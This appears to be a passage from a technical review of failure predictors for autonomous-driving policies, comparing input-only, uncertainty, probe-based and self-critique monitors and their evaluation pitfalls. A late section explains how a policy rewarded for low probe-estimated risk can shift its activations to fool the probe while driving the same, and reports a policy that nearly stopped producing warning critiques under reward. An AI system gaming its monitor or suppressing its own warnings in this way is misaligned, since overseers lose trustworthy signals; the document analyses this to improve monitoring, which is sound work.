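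Replanning is a less reliable sign of failure in traffic than in the robot-arm tests. In most of those tests, objects stay where they are until the robot moves them, so repeated replanning usually means that the policy is in difficulty. A good driving policy has to change its plan quickly when a cyclist swerves, which could trigger a false alarm. A missed failure is more dangerous. If the policy has not detected a bus, it may plan a smooth path into the bus and stick to that plan, just as a robot arm can steadily carry out the wrong action.

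Cars also leave less time for a warning. The monitor built by Ahmed and colleagues typically detected π0.5's failures ten steps after they began, which is still useful if the arm can stop and try again. A car travelling at 10 metres per second may already have hit something by then. Stopping is also riskier on a busy road than at a table.

Failures are also much rarer on the road, so the same detector would raise far more false alarms for each true one. If half of all attempts fail, as in the real-robot data of Gu and colleagues, a detector that catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of successes is right in 89% of its alarms. If one driving scene in 1,000 ends in failure, it is right in only about 0.8%. At that rate, recording 30 failures, the number Gu and colleagues had for each task, would take about 30,000 scenes.

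## Failures from unfamiliar scenes and failures from poor training

A policy trained only in sunshine may leave the road in snow. Another policy may leave the road on a sunny day, at a bend from its own training data, because its developers trained it badly. A predictor that looks for unusual images should warn only of the failure in the snow.

Stocco and colleagues take this distinction from SOTIF, a car-industry standard on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. The standard traces failures to "external unknown" conditions, such as weather missing from the training data, and to "internal uncertain" conditions, such as too little training data or badly chosen training settings.

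The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that engineers can build an input-only monitor without examining the network's internals, but that this independence makes it hard to anticipate which inputs that particular network will get wrong. It recommends input-only monitors when the policy's intended conditions are clearly defined and the policy makes no errors within them. VAD doesn't meet that requirement, and novelty scores predicted its failures little better than chance.

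*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared four predictors on both causes of failure. The input-only predictor did best in extreme weather and worst on badly trained policies, which fits the argument. But the best predictor for badly trained policies probably didn't use information from those policies either.

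### Four ways to score a camera image

The driving policy was DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network that turns one front-camera image into a steering angle. Each of the four predictors computes a score and raises an alarm when the score is higher than in normal driving. None of them learns from recorded failures.

SelfOracle, from 2020, uses only the image. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. This one squeezes each image into just two numbers. It trains on sunny images from the policy's own training data, so it rebuilds a sunny road fairly well and a snowy one badly. The score is the average squared error over all N pixel values:

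u = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a value in the original image and x′ᵢ the same value in the rebuilt one.

ThirdEye measures how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. For a policy f and an image x, this is the derivative

h = ∂f/∂x

ThirdEye averages the result over 20 slightly altered copies of the image to smooth out noise. On a normal stretch of road, the resulting map is brightest along the edges of the lane. Before a failure, some of the brightness may move to the background. Grewal and colleagues used a version that scores how much the map changes from one frame to the next.

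Dropout, which reruns one network with random parts switched off, and ensembles both score the spread of several steering angles for the same image. With M angles Oᵢ and an average of Ō, the score is

u = √((1/M) Σ (Oᵢ − Ō)²)

If five networks give 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, the score is 0.6. If they give −5, 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees, the average is still 5, but the score is 7.1.

### The test on a simulated track

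Grewal and colleagues reused recordings from the ThirdEye study, in which a car drives around a closed track in the Udacity simulator at 30 miles per hour, with no other traffic. A failure means leaving the track. In 21 laps, the policy drove through heavy snow, rain or fog, or through changes between day and night, often in combination. In another 30 laps, the weather was milder and the light stayed normal.

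The last 20 laps were sunny, but the policies were faulty. Stocco and colleagues had deliberately damaged them with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common development mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data or a poor learning rate. They had discarded policies that failed all the time, so the remaining ones could drive but sometimes left the track.

The recordings contain 265 failures. For each one, Grewal and colleagues checked whether a predictor raised an alarm in the one-second windows one, two and three seconds beforehand. They combined precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall R, the share of failures caught, into the F3 score:

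F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

F3 gives recall much more weight than precision, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. A predictor with 43% precision and 95% recall scores 85 out of 100. With the two numbers swapped, it would score 45.

The table shows F3 averaged over the three warning times:

| Predictor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Damaged policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 |
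| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 |

SelfOracle beat the five-network ensemble in extreme weather but fell far behind on damaged policies. ThirdEye did much better on damaged policies than in bad weather, though it trailed the ensemble on both. The ensemble did well on everything and took only 2.5 milliseconds per image, while ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long.

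The weather scores depend heavily on the details of the test. In the original ThirdEye study, which used the same recordings, ThirdEye scored 80 in extreme weather and SelfOracle only 33. Grewal and colleagues attribute the differences between these scores and theirs to measuring the time windows more accurately. They also chose the best alarm threshold for each predictor, which for SelfOracle was stricter than in the earlier study. The 33 is doubtful because Stocco and colleagues also report a precision of 23% and a recall of 87% for SelfOracle, which would give an F3 of about 68.

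ThirdEye's lead on damaged policies is more reliable, since it appears in both studies. In the earlier one, ThirdEye scored 96 and SelfOracle 69.

### SelfOracle warns late

SelfOracle did not miss the failures of damaged policies altogether. It caught most of them, but only at the last moment:

| Predictor | Caught 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 82% | 49% | 41% |
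| ThirdEye | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 96% | 81% |

A badly trained policy eventually steers the car into an unfamiliar scene, somewhere a good driver would not go. When the car is halfway over the edge line, the camera image no longer resembles the training images, and SelfOracle can detect that. Stocco and colleagues describe a damaged policy that drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's crossed the threshold only afterwards.

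An image-based novelty score can reveal the effects of poor training, but often too late. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers about 13 metres in the last second.

### Which networks produced the warning?

Grewal and colleagues call dropout and ensembles "white-box" methods, meaning that they use the policy's internals. This description is probably wrong for damaged policies.

The original DAVE-2 could not provide the scores the researchers needed, so they trained new networks, including 138 for the ensembles. They trained them on normal sunny images and kept only those that could drive several laps without an error. They mention no damaged versions of these networks. The 265 failures, however, came from existing recordings of other policies driving. If the new networks had driven the car, each ensemble would have produced its own set of failures.

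Good networks therefore appear to have scored the camera images recorded while a damaged policy was driving. They could disagree when the car was in an unusual position, but their disagreement contained no information about the damaged policy's computation. The ensemble was in effect an input-only predictor, like SelfOracle. The same applies to dropout, which also used newly trained networks.

The ensemble's score of 93 against SelfOracle's 57 therefore shows that the images contained early signs of failure that SelfOracle's score did not pick up. It is not evidence that reading the failing policy gives an advantage. Networks trained to steer may respond more strongly than an autoencoder to a small shift in lane position, because the shift changes the correct steering angle but alters only a few pixels.

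The situation is also unrealistic. Every network in the ensembles could complete the sunny track on which the damaged policies failed, so a developer who had such networks could use one of them to drive the car. In practice, developers use the best policy they have, and copies trained the same way will probably share its weaknesses.

The weather results are less affected, because the policy in those laps was undamaged and the ensembles had learned from the same kind of sunny images. The ensembles were probably about as good as the policy, as the members of a real ensemble would be.

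ThirdEye is different because Stocco and colleagues computed its maps from the 20 damaged policies themselves. But its score of 84 has another problem, because both studies counted false alarms only on sunny laps driven by the undamaged policy.

A monitor that sounded continuously whenever a damaged policy was driving, and stayed silent otherwise, would catch every failure without false alarms, but it couldn't tell anyone when the car was about to leave the road. ThirdEye may work partly like this. In the 2022 study, its recall on damaged policies was 100%, 99% and 100% at one, two and three seconds before failure, so it did not rise as the failure approached. Stocco and colleagues attribute these steady results to the relatively high uncertainty that such policies always have.

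The same scoring rewards a monitor that merely recognises bad weather, since none of the laps used to count false alarms had any.

### Copies with the same damage

In *MarMot*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem with the ensembles. For each kind of damage, they trained ten networks with that damage and used the networks' disagreement as the score. They did the same for dropout. The recordings came from the ThirdEye study and from a small rover following coloured tape around two indoor circuits.

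Their own predictor, MarMot, runs the policy a second time on an altered image and checks whether the answer changes as it should. In the mirror test, a policy that steers s degrees on an image x should steer −s degrees on its mirror image x′. The score is the size of the mismatch:

u = |−f(x) − f(x′)|

MarMot runs the policy on altered copies of an image and checks whether the steering changes as it should. A mirror image should reverse the steering, so if the policy steers 5 degrees to the left on the original and only 1 degree to the right on the mirror image, the score is 4. In another test, changing the contrast should not change the steering. MarMot doesn't require the policy's activations, but its user must be able to run the policy on extra images.

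The table shows the share of damaged-policy failures that each predictor caught:

| Predictor | Rover, circuit 1 | Rover, circuit 2 | Udacity simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror test | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| MarMot, contrast test | 77% | 77% | 88% |
| SelfOracle | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Ensemble with the same damage | 53% | 33% | 22% |
| Dropout with the same damage | 50% | 33% | 46% |

In the simulator, the damaged ensemble caught only 22% of failures, whereas the five-network ensemble of Grewal and colleagues had caught 92% on average. The thresholds differed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and the damaged ensemble's was 0.419, worse than guessing. (This figure is imprecise, since Ayerdi and colleagues seem to have had only ten stretches of normal driving for comparison.)

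Copies of a network that have the same fault can all give the same wrong answer. If poor training makes the network steer almost straight ahead, all ten copies will miss the bend and their disagreement will stay low. The comparison suggests that the ensembles in the 2024 study did well because they did not share the policy's fault, which supports using independent monitors.

MarMot's results show that a failing policy's own responses can still be used to predict its failure. Its best test caught more failures than any other predictor on all three tracks, although the best test differed between the simulator and the rover. On the rover, MarMot's scores for damaged policies also hardly got worse when alarms had to come four seconds before a failure.

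SelfOracle's results are harder to generalise. It caught 79% of failures in the simulator, where any alarm in the stretch before a failure counted, however late. The same version caught none on the rover, and it also missed about 90% of the failures caused by corrupted images.

Ayerdi and colleagues then recorded damaged policies that completed their laps, which neither of the other two studies did. With the original threshold, the mirror test raised false alarms on 53% of these laps on one circuit and 23% on the other. Its AUROC was 1, so a higher threshold could have separated these laps perfectly from the recordings that ended in failure. The damaged ensemble's AUROCs were only 0.605 and 0.659.

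Still, the policies that completed their laps had milder damage than those that failed, so the mirror test may have measured how badly a policy was damaged. That is useful before a car leaves the factory, but it doesn't show at which bend the policy will fail. The test also assumes that lane keeping is symmetric. On the street with the delivery van, a mirrored image would put the car on the wrong side of the road.

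### How to test the failing policy's own signal

A better experiment would have one damaged policy drive many laps and record its activations and the camera images. Suppose the policy takes the same right-hand bend 100 times, from slightly different positions, and leaves the road 20 times. A useful predictor has to give those 20 approaches higher risk scores than the 80 safe ones. Recognising the bend, the weather or the damage would not help, because these are the same every time.

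Researchers could then compute each score twice from the same images, once with the damaged policy and once with a good network of the same design. If dropout predicts the 20 failures better in the damaged policy than in the good network, the failing policy's computation adds useful information. If the good network does as well or better, the warning comes from the scene and the good network's response to it.

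The experiment also needs simple baselines, such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its last few steering angles. A car drifting steadily towards the edge will probably leave the road, whatever the cause. Sharifi and colleagues predicted safety violations in lane keeping from the policy's past outputs, the driving conditions and the recent history of the safety measure, without using anything from inside the policy. None of the studies of damaged policies compared its predictors with such a baseline.

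A final comparison would be to subtract the good network's steering angle from the damaged policy's. The difference might predict failures better than any uncertainty score, and computing it requires only the policy's output and a second network.

### Confident mistakes and later studies

Work since 2024 has weakened the case for relying on uncertainty alone. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a search program to create difficult cases for dropout, some where the policy was uncertain but drove correctly and others where it was certain but wrong. The predictors had worked well on the original simulations but did significantly worse on these cases. The uncertain but correct cases alone lowered F3 by 18 points. Because the program deliberately searched for such cases, the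 results don't show how common they are on the road.

The ranking of methods isn't settled either. *Uncertainty propagation from sensor data to deep learning models* (2025) found that dropout uncertainty was more closely related to driving safety than ensemble disagreement was, while Grewal and colleagues' results suggest the reverse. The two methods also flagged quite different images as uncertain, so they can't both be measuring the same weakness of the policy.

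Larger policies that plan whole paths have proved harder to monitor than lane-keeping policies. *Centaur* (2025) tested several uncertainty scores on a planner called Hydra-MDP and counted a scene as a failure if the planner received a driving score of zero. The best uncertainty score, cluster entropy, identified 62.8% of these failures. In the 2026 study by Liang and colleagues, probes trained on a policy's activations ranked moments by their risk of failure within two seconds with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a measure of how much the plan kept changing. But each method gave a warning before only about half of the failures. Neither study separates failures in unfamiliar scenes from those in ordinary ones.

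*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses different detectors for different failures. It sorts failures by how they look, not by what caused them. One detector identifies erratic behavior by comparing the policy's successive plans. The other uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. It is meant for policies that are consistently wrong, such as one that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. The robot stops if either detector raises an alarm.

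FIPER, the robot-arm detector of Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the images are unfamiliar and the planned actions also vary, so it should miss a badly trained policy's failures in a familiar scene. Sentinel's rule avoids this gap, but it produces the false alarms of both of its detectors.

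## Whether a policy can act on its own warning

Suppose a probe reads a policy's activations and correctly predicts that the car will hit a delivery van in two seconds. A sceptic can ask why the policy still drives into the van, since it computed those activations itself. If they contain a real warning, the policy should be able to use it to avoid the collision, so perhaps a policy that can't do this never had the warning.

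Part of the answer is that the probe was trained on a record of the policy's collisions, which the policy never had. Imitation training shows a policy what human drivers did, but not how its own plans turn out. The policy's activations may follow a certain pattern before most collisions, but without that record there is no way to tell that the pattern means danger.

Developers could still train the policy on the same record or feed the warning back into its planning. Whether that helps depends on why the policy didn't already use the information.

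### Why the information may go unused

Imitation training penalises rare failures only slightly. If a policy fails in one scene in 1,000, and a better plan there would be 2 metres closer to the human's path, fixing the failure lowers the average loss by only 2 millimetres. Planning 2 millimetres closer to the human's path in every scene would lower it by the same amount. Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, point out that networks with no sensor input have beaten leading policies on nuScenes when scored only by distance from the human's path.

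Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, tested what happens when training does target a policy's failures. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark that takes a four-second plan for a recorded scene and simulates the car following it. Its score is

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap, EP how much progress it makes, and C how comfortable the ride is. Each lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the combined score by 100. A plan that leaves the drivable area gets a combined score of zero, even if it scores well on comfort.

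RefineDrive ran its policy on training scenes, picked out the plans that collided or left the road, and trained the policy on a description of each failure together with a similar but safe path. It then used reinforcement learning that rewarded safety ahead of progress. The score rose from 87.7 to 91.7, and the share of plans that stayed on the road rose from 95.8% to 98.2%. The policy got no new sensors and no checking step while driving, so its original inputs were enough to avoid many of these failures. But RefineDrive did not check whether the policy's activations before this training already contained a warning of them.

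A policy can also represent a danger without changing its plan. Xiong and colleagues found a plan that led into a car the policy had detected, and Jeon and colleagues improved some plans by correcting what the policy represented about other vehicles. Models that write out their reasoning have a similar weakness. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) removed the written reasoning from driving models and found that their planning scores hardly changed, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and navigation lowered the scores a lot. The paper calls the reasoning a by-product of training.

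In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5 with texts that called for contradictory behavior. In the one scene they tested, the model's planned path stayed the same. They also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how far its path was from the human's. That comparison can't show whether any particular model uses its own answers, but it is a reason to doubt that a written warning will change the plan. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a separate monitor that checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre the model has described.

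Even a policy that responds to a warning needs a better plan. A risk of 80% doesn't tell the policy whether to brake, steer left or wait, and braking hard is a poor choice with a truck close behind. Luo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-VLA*, measured which kinds of feedback help. Their policy planned a path, received written feedback based on the simulator's evaluation, and planned again. They then left out one part of the feedback at a time:

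| Feedback | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| None | 88.4 |
| Complete | 93.2 |
| Without the overall verdict | 93.1 |
| Without the suggested correction | 92.9 |
| Without the diagnosis of the cause | 92.4 |
| Without the comparison with the human's path | 92.1 |

Leaving out the verdict made almost no difference, but the diagnosis also implies that the plan was bad. The comparison with the human's path helped most, but a policy on the road has no human path to compare with. Luo and colleagues didn't test the verdict alone, so the result doesn't show how much a bare warning would help.

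### Counterfactual VLA

In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model to criticise and revise its own plan. The model receives the car's recent motion and two seconds of video from two front cameras. It first describes its plan for the next 6.4 seconds in words, with separate entries for speed, turning and lane changes. For example, the plan might be to keep the same speed for 0.9 seconds and then accelerate, while going straight and staying in the lane.

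The model can then produce a path immediately, or it can first write a critique and a revised plan and base the path on that plan. In one scene, the critique mentioned a pedestrian who was crossing, and the revised plan was to slow down and wait. The same network writes the original plan, the critique and the revision, so the critique comes from the policy itself.

To make the training data, Peng and colleagues began with a version of the model that described its plans but never criticised them. To find scenes where a better description would have improved the path, they generated six paths for each training scene from the model's own description and six from a correct description derived from the human's drive. They kept a scene if the best path from the model's description was more than 0.5 metres from the human's on average and the correct description led to a closer path.

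A larger vision-language model then received the video and both descriptions. It explained in up to 80 words why the first plan was worse, and was instructed not to reveal that it had seen the correct one. This produced about 200,000 examples, each with a flawed plan, a critique, a corrected plan and a path. The training loss excluded the flawed plan so the model wouldn't learn to repeat the mistake. Peng and colleagues later repeated the process with the trained model to create a second round of examples.

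The table shows results without route information. The model produces six paths per scene, so there is an error for the best of the six and an average over all of them:

| Model | Best path | Average path | Collisions | Off road | Plans criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.928 m | 1.828 m | 2.44% | 7.20% | – |
| Description, no critique | 0.841 m | 1.622 m | 2.24% | 6.25% | – |
| Counterfactual VLA, round 1 | 0.765 m | 1.561 m | 1.91% | 6.01% | 14.8% |
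| Counterfactual VLA, round 2 | 0.765 m | 1.503 m | 1.94% | 5.83% | 8.3% |

The 17.6% reduction in path error and 20.5% improvement in safety reported in the abstract compare the second-round model with the one that only produces paths. Compared with the model that describes its plans but doesn't criticise them, the second-round model had 9% less error on its best path and 13% fewer collisions. The test was open-loop and covered collisions up to five seconds ahead.

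### How much the critique contributed

Peng and colleagues also switched the critiques off, or forced the model to write one for every plan:

| Version | Best path | Average path |
|---|---|---|
| Description, no critique | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
| The same, with extra training on the selected scenes | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| Counterfactual VLA (round 1), critiques off | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
| Counterfactual VLA (round 1), model decides | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
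| Counterfactual VLA (round 1), critique every time | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |
| Correct description supplied | 0.483 m | 0.997 m |

With critiques off, the model kept about two-thirds of its improvement in the best path, and its average path was closer to the human's than with critiques on. The average matters because a car can follow only one of the six paths, and the best one isn't known in advance. Extra training on the selected scenes, without any critiques, had nearly the same effect, so most of the gain seems to come from training on scenes the model had got wrong. The comparison doesn't include collision rates, so it is unclear whether the critiques prevented any collisions.

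Supplying the correct description nearly halved the error, which suggests that the main difficulty is finding the better plan. The model often made good plans worse when it had to criticise every plan, and sometimes when it could choose whether to criticise. On a straight road, it added a lane change because the left lane looked less busy, while the human driver stayed in lane. At a junction where another vehicle was cutting in, it rejected moving off as ignoring a red light and planned to wait for the full 6.4 seconds, although the human driver moved off after 4.5.

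The model wrote critiques more often in scenes where its errors were larger, so they may work as warnings. But Peng and colleagues tested only whether the critiques improved driving. If the model's initial plans collided about as often as those of the version without critiques, 2.24% of the time, then at most 15% of first-round critiques concerned a plan with a collision. To test the critiques as predictions, researchers would have to label each initial plan as a failure or success, then calculate the AUROC of the probability the model assigns to starting a critique.

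### ReflectDrive and other separate critics

*Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReflectDrive, which uses fixed rules rather than the policy to judge whether a planned path is safe. The policy builds the path from positions on a fine grid and can regenerate part of it while keeping the rest. A safety scorer checks the path for collisions and departures from the road. At the first unsafe point, a search tries nearby grid positions and keeps the one with the best score, and the policy then regenerates the path around it. One to three repairs are usually enough.

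This process raised the NAVSIM score from 84.8 to 91.1. Repairs alone raised it to 90.3, and the rest of the gain came from proposing several destinations and choosing the best resulting path. The scorer assumed that other road users would keep a constant speed. When it was given their true future positions instead, the score rose to 94.7, almost the same as the human drivers' 94.8. A more accurate scorer therefore made the policy drive much better, as measured by this benchmark. However, the scorer uses much the same rules as the benchmark, so the search was improving the test score directly. Real traffic also contains dangers that these rules don't cover.

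*DriveSafer* adds penalties for unsafe paths during training and a similar check while driving. The check slightly varies the planned speed, heading and sideways position, then uses a map and forecasts of other road users to choose the safest path. The number of scenes with a NAVSIM score of zero fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Sural and Rajkumar don't report the effects of the penalties and the check separately. The forecasts come from the policy's own network, so if the policy doesn't detect a bus, the check could miss it too, as happened with CATPlan.

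### Reflection models in 2026

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) revisited self-criticism in *Intend, Reflect, Refine*. Their model, IRR-Drive, drafts a rough path, generates a bird's-eye view of the predicted scene a few seconds later, describes the risks, and revises the path. A version that always reflected in this way scored only 0.2 points higher on NAVSIM than one that never did. The version that always reflected kept safer time gaps but made less progress, so reflection mostly made it more cautious.

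Reflection also slowed the model. The version that always reflected took 3.03 seconds per scene, long enough for a car at 10 metres per second to travel 30 metres. The version without reflection took 1.46 seconds, which is already too long for a sudden hazard. The final model reflected in about a fifth of scenes, took 1.70 seconds on average and scored 91.3.

Other developers use criticism only in training, so it adds no delay on the road. *Reflect-VLA* trained its policy to make the same choices without feedback that it would have made with feedback. This raised the score from 88.4 to 91.5, about two-thirds of the gain from complete feedback. In *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026), a larger model diagnoses the policy's failures and helps produce corrected paths for training.

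| System | Critic | Is the critic the policy? | When it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual VLA | Written critique | Yes | While driving |
| IRR-Drive | Forecast of the scene and written comment | Yes | While driving |
| ReflectDrive | Safety rules | No | While driving |
| DriveSafer | Safety rules using the policy's forecasts | Partly | While driving |
| Reflect-VLA | Feedback from the simulator's evaluation | No | In training |
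| RefineDrive | Failure reports from the simulator | No | In training |

The evaluations of these six systems measure how well the policy drives when it uses the criticism or after it has trained on it. They don't show how many failures the critic caught or how many good plans it criticised. A critic that predicts failures poorly could still improve driving, for example by making the car slower everywhere.

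### Warnings that erase their own evidence

A warning that prevents a failure also makes the predictor harder to evaluate. Suppose a predictor gives 100 warnings, and the policy would have failed after 80 of them. A backup system takes over every time and drives safely. The log contains 100 takeovers and no failures, and it would look the same if only 20 warnings had been correct.

The predictor's apparent precision depends entirely on how engineers count the takeovers:

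| How the log counts a takeover | Apparent precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|
| As a success, because nothing happened | 0% | 80% |
| As a failure, because the car needed help | 100% | 80% |
| Not at all | Unknown | 80% |

Training the next predictor on this log makes the problem worse. If takeovers count as successes, the new predictor learns that the 80 most clearly dangerous scenes are safe. If they count as failures, it learns to repeat the 20 false alarms. Any failures the old predictor missed are the only real ones left in the log, so the new predictor learns mainly from cases the old one couldn't recognise.

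This is an argument rather than a measured result. None of the reflection studies let warnings trigger takeovers on the road. Kuhn avoided the problem at BMW by applying his predictors to recorded drives, where they couldn't influence when a driver took over.

Engineers could get unbiased evidence by ignoring a random sample of warnings. If they ignored 10 of the 100, they should expect eight failures, and the true precision could still plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Eight failures may be acceptable for a robot arm that drops cups, but not for a car in traffic.

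### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Engineers can instead use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. They restore the scene at the moment of the warning, let the policy continue, and record whether it fails. They can do this for all 100 warnings, and for a sample of moments without a warning, to find failures that were avoided only by luck.

RefineDrive comes closest to this among the reflection models. Sun and colleagues ran the policy's plans through a simulator to find failures, and trained on 32,650 pairs of failed and corrected paths. However, they started from ordinary recorded scenes rather than takeovers, and used the failures to improve the policy, not to evaluate a predictor.

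Replaying a takeover is harder because other road users may have reacted to it. Suppose the backup system stopped behind the delivery van and the oncoming cyclist rode on. In the replay, the policy pulls out instead. Chen and colleagues note that NAVSIM's simulation is non-reactive. The cyclist would therefore follow the recorded path into the car, although a real cyclist might have braked. The replay could also miss a failure if the policy would have made another driver swerve into its path.

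These errors distort the estimate of the predictor's precision. If the simulator gives the wrong result in 10% of replays, it confirms 72 of the 80 correct warnings and 2 of the 20 false ones, so the measured precision is 74% instead of 80%. Replay is still much more informative than a log without failures, especially for simple cases such as a car about to leave the road, where other people's reactions matter less.

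### What retraining does to each predictor

Developers update their policies regularly, and every update can make a predictor out of date. An internal predictor is the most likely to go out of date, because it depends on what particular activations mean. For example, one activation might be high before most failures, but after retraining, a different activation might be high instead. A probe that reads the first activation would then no longer give useful warnings, even if the policy drives exactly as before. Small updates may change the activations less, but engineers can't assume this without testing the probe on the new policy's failures.

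| Predictor | What survives an update | What engineers have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | Its design and the recorded scenes | Collect new activations and failures, then retrain |
| Novelty score on activations | Its design | Refit it to the new activations, without failure labels |
| Trained predictor on the planned path | The meaning of the path in metres | Check which paths now lead to failure |
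| Input-only predictor | The meaning of the images | Update the policy's track record |
| Safety rule with its own sensors | The rule and its perception | Measure which of the new policy's failures it misses |

An input-only predictor still runs after the policy is updated, so it can be outdated without anyone noticing. If the new policy handles busy junctions well but brakes late behind trailers, the old predictor keeps warning at junctions and gives no warning behind trailers.

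Engineers can usually get new open-loop labels quickly by running the new policy on old recordings. Labels from real disengagements take much longer to replace because they describe what the old policy did while driving.

The table rests mostly on argument, but a related problem appeared in two of the reflection studies. Chen and colleagues labeled scenes as easy or hard using an early version of their policy, then found the labels unsuitable for later training because the policy's abilities had changed. Peng and colleagues tested a model with route information that trained only on critiques of the latest version's mistakes. Adding critiques from the previous round raised the average path error from 1.390 to 1.441 metres and the share of plans the model criticised from 12.3% to 29.9%, though the error of the best path fell slightly.

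### Rewarding a policy for low predicted risk

Developers might try to combine prediction and training by rewarding the policy when a probe reports low risk:

reward = driving score − λ · g(h)

Here g(h) is the failure probability that the probe computes from the activations h, and λ is its weight in the reward. The policy can increase this reward by driving more safely or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects danger.

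The second way can be very easy. Suppose a linear probe's weighted sum of the activations is 1.39, which corresponds to a risk of 80%. Training could shift the activations by a constant amount that lowers the sum by 4, and change the next layer to subtract that shift. The probe's risk estimate would then fall to about 7%, while the car followed exactly the same path. Freezing the probe doesn't prevent this, because the change is in the policy's weights.

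An output-based predictor is harder to fool in this way, since the policy has to change its path to change the score. But the policy may learn to produce paths that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, or to stop whenever it is uncertain. An input-only predictor's score doesn't depend on the current plan, so the policy can lower it only by steering towards scenes that look safer. That might mean taking a sensible detour or avoiding every busy junction.

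None of the reflection studies trained a policy against a learned failure predictor, but two measured similar effects with known scores. In RefineDrive, rewarding the overall NAVSIM score directly raised it from 88.6 to 91.1. Progress improved from 82.0 to 87.2, but the collision score fell from 98.7 to 98.2 and the time-gap score from 95.9 to 94.9. The policy gained more from driving faster than it lost from driving less safely. With a reward that put safety first, the policy reached the same progress without lowering either safety score.

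In IRR-Drive, rewarding only the driving score improved driving but reduced the share of scenes with reflection from 11.1% to 1.9%. The policy had almost stopped producing criticism that a person or backup system could have used as a warning. Chen and colleagues had to add a separate reward to bring reflection back.

Developers who train a policy against a predictor can reserve a second predictor for testing. If the first predictor's risk estimates fall sharply after training but the second's don't, the policy has probably learned to lower the first predictor's estimates without driving more safely. The second predictor should use different information, such as the planned path and an independent sensor, because a shift in the activations could cause errors in two similar probes at once. Developers can also test with simulated failures, as long as they keep those scenes out of training.

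## Whether accurate failure prediction is self-knowledge

A high AUROC for a failure predictor doesn't show that the driving policy has any knowledge of its own failures. The predictor may be like a driving instructor who correctly expects a pupil to stall at the next hill start when the pupil expects no trouble.

### Four tests

Accuracy is the easiest test to pass, because the predictor only has to rank failures above successes. If a policy fails mostly at busy junctions, a predictor that warns at every busy junction will score well, but it would give the same warnings about any other policy. Similarly, Advani and colleagues could predict VAD's heading errors fairly well from the route command alone.

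A specific predictor must track this policy's failures, not just difficult scenes. For example, it should warn when the car is behind a trailer if this policy brakes too late there and most others don't. But an instructor in the passenger seat could learn to do this too, without access to the network.

A prediction shows privileged access if it uses information that an outside observer can't get from the policy's inputs and outputs. In practice, the observer should be a strong predictor trained on the same scenes, plans and failures. A probe would pass this test if it detected that the policy represented a cyclist too weakly, and the observer couldn't detect this from the images or the current plan. The policy may still drive on if its planning module doesn't respond to the weak representation.

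The last test is whether the policy uses the warning. A policy would pass if it slowed down whenever it represented the cyclist weakly, and stopped doing so once engineers removed the signal of that weakness. Using a warning isn't enough for self-knowledge, though. A policy may also slow down when it receives an alarm from a separate predictor that sees only the input, but it is then responding to another system's warning rather than to its own weak representation of the cyclist.

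### Whose knowledge does a probe reveal?

Engineers train a probe to predict failures by comparing the policy's activations with recorded outcomes that the policy never received. The probe's predictions might therefore reflect the policy's own knowledge, or only what the engineers learned from that comparison.

An analogy with tree rings supports the second view. Scientists can date a drought from a piece of wood after matching rings with rainfall records, but nobody concludes that the tree knows about droughts. A policy's activations may likewise correlate with failure, although only someone with outcome records can identify the pattern that predicts it. With different labels, engineers could use the same activations to train a probe for rain or traffic density. Mahato and Ren take the high AUROC of their probe for the robot policy OpenVLA to mean only that a linear probe can decode the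 label. They did not alter the activations to test whether the policy's behavior depended on them.

The argument for crediting the policy with self-knowledge is that a linear probe can do little by itself, because it only computes a weighted sum. Given raw camera pixels, it could hardly recognise a van, let alone a plan that passes too close to one. If it succeeds with the policy's activations, the policy must have already computed most of what the prediction needs, and the probe uses the labels only to learn which pattern means failure. Similarly, an interpreter needs many examples to learn a language, but a warning they translate still comes from the speaker. The robot-arm detector SAFE supports this argument, because it recognised failures on tasks for which it had no labels.

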